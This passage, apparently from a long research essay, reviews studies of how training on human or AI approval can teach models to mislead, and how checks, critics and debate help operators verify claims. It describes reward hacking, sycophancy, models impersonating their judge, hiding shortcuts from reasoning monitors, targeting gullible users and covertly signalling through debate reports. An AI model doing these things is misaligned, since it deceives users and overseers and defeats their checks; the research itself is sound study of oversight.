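The task was also easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so a model without labels had no incentive either way. With labels, the model could identify the half of cases in which correcting the user earned more points. It therefore had many examples of evaluators who preferred the truth, and only had to extend the pattern to a stricter evaluator. People can't provide such examples when they label cases they don't understand.

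In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on political articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 64.8 percent of cases if its training articles had correct labels, and in 49.8 percent if they had none. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, was even-handed in 82.0 percent, though it refused to answer more often. Correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the slanted training. The grader was an AI model related to the one that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

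Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that developers may describe the evaluator wrongly, and the model may then learn to exploit the mismatch. They reply that describing one's feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. The second is that the model may treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator it faces, and disregard a description that fits none of them. They expect the model to take the description at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain. This second objection is serious for a capable agent, because every real operator can be fooled. No training case can show the agent what to do for an ideal evaluator, so an agent that kept answering as its actual operator would expect could have the same perfect training record as an honest one.

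## What happened when models were trained on approval

In theory, training on approval can reward persuasion as well as accuracy. To find out how much of each real models learn, researchers have trained models on the approval of people or other models, using questions with known answers so that they could measure accuracy separately. If approval rises and accuracy doesn't, the model has become more convincing without being right more often, and premise 4 fails for that model.

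### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established the right answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, 34 on average.

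The researchers tried three rewards, each in a separate training run:

- *Task-specific*: a reward model for the reading task that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments.
- *General*: a reward model for the reading task that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own requests.
- *Simple tests*: a reward for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. People in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average, and this reward imitated them.

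Evaluators then judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
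|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved with any of the rewards. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from changes in its answers to those questions, not from a change in which questions it missed.

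With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. If half of the answers were right, the evaluators must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. In that case the likelihood ratio was below 1, so their acceptance was evidence against an answer.

The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

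Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3 percent, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

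When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less. In the reading task, this training did not improve the models' arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The flawed rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the rise in acceptance of wrong outputs.

The researchers also tried a probe on a model trained on approval, and it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. One possible reason for the difference is that the model trained on approval often didn't believe its output was wrong. If so, the probe had no such belief to detect, and the model's convincing falsehoods were honest mistakes.

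### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented their method as standard RLHF and its result as something that could happen to any developer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

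Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the reading task. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check the argument against the text. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of stories that were usually several thousand tokens long. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the shortened stories, and it classified about 88 percent as lacking enough information to determine the answer. A model in this position can rarely work out the right answer, but it can still learn which arguments earn high scores.

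They then reran the reading task with the general reward, but this time gave both models the full story. Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts, so they used Llama 3.1 and had it write its reasoning before its answer instead of after. They also gave the reward model new instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 percent to above 70 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50 percent in the original experiment.

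In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but went back to the missing and shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline. The researchers didn't test those two changes separately.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten texts, and that whether a result counts as intended is a matter of degree.

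The reply has some merit, because real raters do skip long documents. But the evaluators in the same experiment had three minutes with the passage, whereas the reward model was never given it, like a rater who never opens the document. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper doesn't explain the omission or discuss its effects.

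Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so the original measurements still hold for those particular models. People who had the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the models after training. Arguments that had only earned points from a reward model also persuaded people. But the original experiment no longer shows how large this effect would be when the reward can depend on the facts.

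The criticism weakens the programming result less. That reward did depend on running the program, though on only two tests. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut short, and programs had to fit within 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

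If the software agent's raters judged its explanations about file uploads without access to the upload code, a true explanation and an invented one could have received the same reward.

### Training on a weaker model's verdicts

In a later experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the problem of missing information by using mathematics problems, where the judge had everything it needed to work out the answer (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge was a small AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It read each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts became the reward for a more capable model. This method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

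When the judge solved the problems itself, it got about 67 percent right. The model in training began slightly below that level and reached 72.6 percent on problems it hadn't trained on. So training on a fallible judge's approval improved accuracy at first. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the facts also declined, so the judge's acceptance became weaker evidence that an answer was right.

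The model had learned to tailor its solutions to the judge, using authoritative language, skipping steps and sometimes declaring the problem flawed. It also inserted comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

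The impersonation worked like the claim of the security team's approval in the earlier example, where accuracy also rose before it fell. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only a steadily rising reward.

### A critic with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues also tried adding a critic. They trained the same model to solve problems as the solver and to argue against solutions as the critic. The judge read both the solution and the critique before deciding. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so raising one lowered the other by the same amount.

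| Reward came from | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, which is 45 percent of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy held and that the judge's verdicts kept tracking the facts. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

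These gains depended on keeping the critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such limit, the critic will probably learn to exploit the judge, but they note that a short limit can also keep it from explaining a subtle error properly.

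Instructions to be fair had little lasting effect. One critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it learned the same habits as a critic instructed to argue as strongly as possible. Some of its objections pointed to steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about wording.

Even when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its peak accuracy back to about the usual level. They suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. A reward that favours true answers often enough can therefore train a model out of giving false ones, at least if it gives them only because it was instructed to.

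The judge was easier to mislead after the researchers weakened it by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

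In another test, the critic was trained on the correct answers and quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. Either way, an adviser can identify a wrong solution and still have trouble convincing a judge that it is wrong.

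The results come from one group's experiments on mathematics, which scored only the final answer. A solution with bad reasoning but the right answer therefore counted as correct, like the patch that was safe for the wrong reason. A judge may also find it harder to recognise a sound critique in subjects where there is no calculation to check.

### Claims that depend less on beliefs

Neither experiment showed whether the models believed the falsehoods that won approval. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with small models trained to satisfy users of a simulated online shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth.

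In each scenario, a customer wanted a feature, such as a high screen resolution, and could see only the prices of three products. The researchers gave the shop's assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information. They recorded how often the assistant said that the product had the feature. The figures are for Llama-3-8b.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
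|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature it knew was present as one it knew was missing, but after training it was only 1.4 times as likely. Features were known to be present, known to be missing, or unknown to the assistant equally often, so it knew that 73 percent of its positive claims were true before training and only 39 percent afterwards. After training, a customer who believed every positive claim would mostly have been believing falsehoods or guesses.

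To estimate the assistant's beliefs, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability that it gave to each answer. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. A model that always says what it believes scores close to 0. So does one that always says the opposite, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores close to 1.

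Training raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly stopped being committed to reporting the facts, rather than becoming confused about them. That is a failure of premise 2, that the agent believes what it says. Their conclusion treats the multiple-choice answers as a measure of belief, but Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often give different answers that don't fit a single belief.

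The assistant in the shop also misled customers in subtler ways. After training, it paltered and made unsupported claims much more often, and its paltering did more damage. When it paltered, the customer's outcome was 0.49 points worse on the researchers' scale before training and 0.89 points worse afterwards. The damage from unsupported claims hardly changed. The rates are uncertain because an AI model did the labelling, and people who labelled some of the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

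The ratings came too early to reflect whether the advice was good. A customer can be pleased to hear that a cheap television has the right resolution and find out only at home that it doesn't. *RLHS* (2025), the earlier paper these models came from, tested having evaluators rate the advice after they saw a simulation of what happened when the customer followed it. Models trained on these later ratings served customers better than models trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. The method needs a simulation that predicts the consequences correctly, which is harder when they unfold over many steps.

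### A penalty on admitting shortcuts

Approval can also affect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without doing the task better.

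Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

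If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the 100 in its reasoning but only 80 of the 126, so the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer words about cheating and might have concluded that the model was cheating less.

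The monitor's evidence also became weaker. Suppose the model never mentions a hack when it hasn't used one. At the start of training, an honest solution is then about 9 times as likely as a hacked one to have reasoning that doesn't mention a hack (1 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 8.9). By the end, it is only 2.7 times as likely.

In a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

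An operator might do something similar without noticing. If she rejects a patch whenever the agent admits to skipping a check, and approves the same patch when the agent doesn't mention it, training on her verdicts could teach the agent to leave out the admission and keep skipping the check.

### Ratings from users

Developers can also train models on users' ratings. OpenAI did so in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

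OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

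The trial with users was unlikely to expose this problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. Even a large developer like OpenAI released a model with this fault after its usual checks. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell whether the ratings alone caused it.

Chandna and colleagues regard such cases as better evidence of the danger than the reading experiment, and stress that users' ratings differ from those of paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which Carroll also co-wrote, examines the dangers of training on what users approve. The risk of targeted manipulation is greater with users because they rate their own conversations and a model can learn to treat different people differently.

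Suppose 95 of every 100 engineers give a thumbs-down when an agent glosses over a flaw, while the other 5 give a thumbs-up because they like a reassuring answer. An agent that reassures everyone will get poor ratings. But if it can recognise the 5 from the way they write, it can reassure only them and get good ratings from all 100. An auditor who reads ten random conversations then has a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the misleading ones.

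### Annotators, users and model judges

No experiment described here trained the same model on the approval of annotators, users and model judges in turn, so there is no basis for ranking the three. They differ in their knowledge and in what a model can gain by misleading them.

Paid annotators have no personal stake in a pleasing answer, and a developer can train them, give them reference material and pay them for being right. Wen and colleagues did this with their evaluators and dropped candidates who agreed with the model too readily, but the evaluators had only minutes for each output. The model in training can exploit their errors and those of the reward model that imitates them. Votes from a site like Chatbot Arena are cheaper, but the voters are anonymous and may spend only about a minute on each comparison.

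Users know what they asked for and may eventually find out whether the advice worked. In the case of the patch, the engineer who has to deal with a break-in learns something no annotator would. But a rating given as soon as the answer arrives can't reflect what users learn later. It also likely depends on what the user hoped to hear, as it probably did in the simulated shop.

A model judge can assess every output several times at little cost, and Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use older models to train newer ones. But if the judge never changes, a trick that works once will keep working. Some of these tricks would be obvious to a person. The judge in the experiment gave a high score to a proof containing a message supposedly from the judge itself, which would have made a human operator suspicious. Errors that people and model judges share, such as a preference for confident writing,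 are harder to notice.

Asking a judge to compare solutions instead of judging each one alone doesn't necessarily help. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at a time, the model in training learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Ordinary RLHF also relies on comparisons, but this result comes from a model judge and may not hold for people.

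An operator who knew where an agent's approval came from would know better which errors to look for. She could try a complicated test if its raters ran two simple ones, or be most careful with answers that please her if users rated it. Companies don't always disclose this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception* mentions one widely reported case in which, as far as its authors knew, nobody had said publicly whether the platform trained on user feedback. If the operator's own approvals go into training, the agent may also be learning which kinds of mistake she tends to miss.

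## Acceptance that depends on checking

An agent may have learned which mistakes its operator misses. She can remove much of this advantage by making her approval depend on checks. A *check* is a test that a false claim has a known chance of failing, however the agent replies. Suppose the agent draws up a conference schedule that must meet ten requirements, and the operator picks one at random and compares it with the room bookings. If the schedule breaks one requirement, she has a one in ten chance of finding it, and nothing the agent writes can change that. Reading the agent's account of how it avoided clashes is not a check, because she doesn't know how often a false account would strike her as odd, and an agent that writes better can make that happen less often.

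### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it lets her verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a path. She can catch the AI's mistakes even if it is wrong more often than she is. How the AI found the path doesn't affect this check, so Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind.

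Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where explanations let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true of people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, so this pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied whether explanations allowed verification. They judged that explanations of law school admission questions did not allow it, yet in a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who read AI explanations of such questions did better than the AI. That result fits Fok and Weld's view that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader and the explanation as well as the task.

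In many tasks, a person can verify little. An explanation of why a defendant will probably reoffend can list the factors behind the forecast, but the reader can't use them to find out what the defendant will do. Sometimes a person can verify only one of the possible answers. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, with the patch, one malicious file that reaches the database proves that the program fails to validate some input, but no single file can prove that it validates every input.

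### A protocol for accepting a claim

How many checks does a claim have to pass before an operator should accept it? In September 2026, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, answered this with an idea from computer science. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and tests the replies. Applied to the schedule, their protocol works like this:

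1. The operator fixes the claim, which is that the schedule meets all its requirements, and the records she will check it against. She writes the complete list of requirements before the agent says anything. If the agent later changes the schedule, a new review begins.
2. She decides what chance of accepting a false claim she will tolerate, such as 5 percent, and how many rounds she can manage.
3. She sets an evidence value to 1.
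4. In each round, she draws a requirement at random, asks the agent for the relevant entries and compares them with the records.
5. If the check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she divides the evidence value by the highest probability with which a false claim could have passed.
6. She accepts the claim when the evidence value reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it.

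She can also ask the agent to clarify something, but the answer doesn't add to the evidence value, and the question uses up a round.

Suppose the claim is false and the evidence value has reached 10. With ten requirements, the next check passes with a probability of at most 0.9. The value rises to 11.1 if the check passes and drops to 0 if it fails, so the average result is at most 10. In every round, a check on a false claim leaves the value no higher on average, so the value averages at most its starting value of 1. It can reach 20 for at most one false claim in 20, since otherwise the average would be higher than 1.

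This limit applies to the whole review and to every strategy the agent could use, including one that adapts to earlier questions. So even if training on acceptance makes the agent more persuasive, the limit still holds. The agent could still make the operator's checks harder to carry out, such as by burying the right entries in a long reply, so her estimate of her own error rate has to allow for that.

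### Ten requirements and one conflict

If the schedule breaks one of its ten requirements, a random check passes with probability 0.9, and *n* independent checks all pass with probability 0.9ⁿ. The evidence value is 19.1 after 28 passed checks, just short of 20, and 21.2 after 29. A schedule that breaks one requirement has a 4.7 percent probability of passing all 29 checks.

Checking each of the ten requirements once would take about a third of the work and would certainly find the conflict. Ten random draws miss it 35 percent of the time because they can repeat some requirements and skip others. When the list is short, the operator should therefore check every requirement.

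Random checks save work when a false claim would fail a large share of them. Suppose an agent claims that a table of numbers, C, is the product of tables A and B. The operator can pick a random column t of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × t) with C × t. If even one entry of C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Five such checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to about 3 percent, and each takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. Random checks don't save work on a long schedule with a single conflict. If there are 100 requirements and each check picks one at random, possibly repeating earlier picks, the operator would need 299 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5 percent, even if she never made a mistake.

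A 5 percent limit on accepting false claims also doesn't mean that 95 percent of accepted claims are true. If the operator makes no mistakes and the agent always supplies the right entries, a sound schedule is about 21 times as likely as an unsound one to pass all 29 checks. If only one schedule in ten is sound, her acceptance raises the chance that a schedule is sound from 10 to 70 percent.

### The cost in rejected true claims

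If nobody made mistakes, a sound schedule would pass every check, and extra checks would cost only time. In practice the agent may cite the wrong entry, or the operator may misread a correct one, and a single failure ends the review. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the operator carries one out correctly. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

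1 − c × (1 − q)

Let a be the lowest probability that an honest agent gives an adequate answer to a question about a true claim. A true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. The next table assumes that the agent always answers adequately and the operator carries out 99 percent of checks correctly.

| Review | Accepts a schedule with one conflict | Accepts a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
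| 29 random checks | at most 4.9% | at least 75% |
| Each of the 10 requirements once | at most 1% | at least 90% |

If she carries out only 90 percent of checks correctly, she needs 32 random checks to stay below 5 percent, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule falls to about 3 percent. The real chance may be higher, because not every mistake makes a sound schedule fail.

Splitting a review into small checks can help if each is much easier than checking everything at once. Zhang and colleagues compare five random checks of a matrix product with one direct multiplication. Under their assumed error rates, a person who multiplies directly accepts up to 6.2 percent of wrong products, while a person who runs the five checks accepts at most 3.3 percent. But if the assumed mental load of direct multiplication is halved, the person multiplying directly accepts only up to 3.4 percent.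 Nobody has measured these loads in people.

An operator will also want to investigate anything that looks suspicious, and she can if she fixes in advance the probability that each round is a random check. If that probability is one half, a schedule with one conflict passes a round with probability at most 0.95, so she needs 59 rounds instead of 29.

The claim about the patch doesn't fit this protocol. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, since nobody can list every input. The operator could review a narrower claim, such as that each of the program's ten input forms calls the validation function. But she has to make the list of forms herself. If she uses the agent's list and it leaves out the upload form, every check can pass while uploads still skip validation.

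### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on people. In their simulations, one AI model answered multiple-choice questions, and a second acted as the judge, challenging the weakest part of the argument until it accepted or rejected the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. In the table, an answer counts as accepted if the judge approved it and the first model never changed it.

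| Questions | Answering model and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |

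The ratio of 12 is based on only two accepted wrong answers. For the first pair of models, acceptance was good evidence on the easier questions but slightly worse than no evidence on the harder ones. The judge asked questions in both cases, but it had no set tests that a wrong answer was known to fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on the harder questions the judge may have lacked the knowledge to test the answers and challenged only what it partly understood. An operator who questions an agent about unfamiliar code could be in the same position, even if she asks many questions.

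The researchers also told Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1 percent of these defences, or 9.1 percent when the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model. The difference could easily be due to chance. These figures cover only two instructions to deceive, whereas the protocol's 5 percent limit would apply to every strategy.

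### Training a model to write checkable solutions

An operator can't check reasoning that she can't follow, and training a model only to be right can make its reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, got slower and less accurate as training went on.

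The researchers then tried a method that rewards solutions a weaker model can check:

1. They trained a small model, the *verifier*, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its training had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the larger model's.
2. They trained the larger model, the *prover*, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the deceptive role, which they called "sneaky", it earned the most for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
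3. They added the new solutions to the training data, trained a fresh verifier on them and repeated the process.

The deceptive role provides each new verifier with wrong solutions that fooled earlier ones. Later verifiers became harder to fool, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed. When the researchers trained separate deceptive provers to attack the verifiers, those provers needed more training to succeed against each later one. The researchers could try only a few kinds of attack, so they can't set an upper limit on the probability that a wrong solution passes, which Zhang and colleagues' protocol requires.

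Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest that a model might avoid it by first reasoning without having to be legible and then writing a separate proof for others to check.

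In a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, the contractors also became worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single flaw, such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. If this result holds up, the method also produces a model that is better at fooling people, and a developer would have to keep the deceptive role away from users. The contractors judged whole solutions and not just final answers, so the method could help an operator notice a safe patch that comes with a false reason.

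### Debate compared with a single adviser

An operator with one agent has to think of every objection herself. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's argument that the judge would miss.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with human judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects. For example, one pair of statements differed on whether the supercomputer Frontier had reached exascale speed (a billion billion calculations per second) in 2022. Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single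 copy, the adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Everyone then chose again.

The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but the main comparison involves only 172 of them.

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
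| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Confidence before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The single adviser changed more minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it raised confidence the most. An operator may therefore feel surer after questioning an agent without having learned anything about whether it is right.

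The debate group's improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct overstates the evidence that debate works better than an adviser. The group started out wrong more often than chance, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, the groups' accuracy differed by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42 percent of the time. More confident judgments tended to be more accurate. Across this group and the participants who had read debates in the group experiments, 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 74 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 75.

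Combining judgments may help too. Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussing the question after reading the debate made participants more confident but not more accurate.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't instruct the models to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

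### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers a possible reason why debate helps some model judges and not others. In the experiments, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A copy of the model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic's only advantage was its ability to find errors.

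They measured the judges with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge with the correct verdict had tested the solution for itself. The table shows these rates of testing and the gain from adding a critic.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from a critic | Judge tested the solution, no critic | Judge tested the solution, with critic |
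|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows were not statistically significant, and the first row's gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment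 can't show which matters more.

A single critique gave almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged in the pairs that improved. For programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser did not produce the same gain. An operator could apply this with little effort by having another system criticise the patch once and then testing for the specific fault it names. These experiments measured only the judges' verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues found that a critic also kept accuracy from falling when they trained a model on such verdicts.

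### True statements that steer the judge

In September 2026, Holland, Zhu and Xue argued in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater could pursue an aim of its own even if debates always ended with the right verdict and everything the debaters said was accurate. A debater can usually win in many ways, so it can choose which true points to make, how to frame them and in what order to present them.

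In one debate protocol, the first debater reports a long series of probabilities and the second may challenge any of them. The judge then estimates the challenged probability and rules against the first debater only if its report was wrong by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. The first debater could send a signal in each report by making the probability 1 point too high or 1 point too low. One report would reveal very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and deviations this small needn't change who wins.

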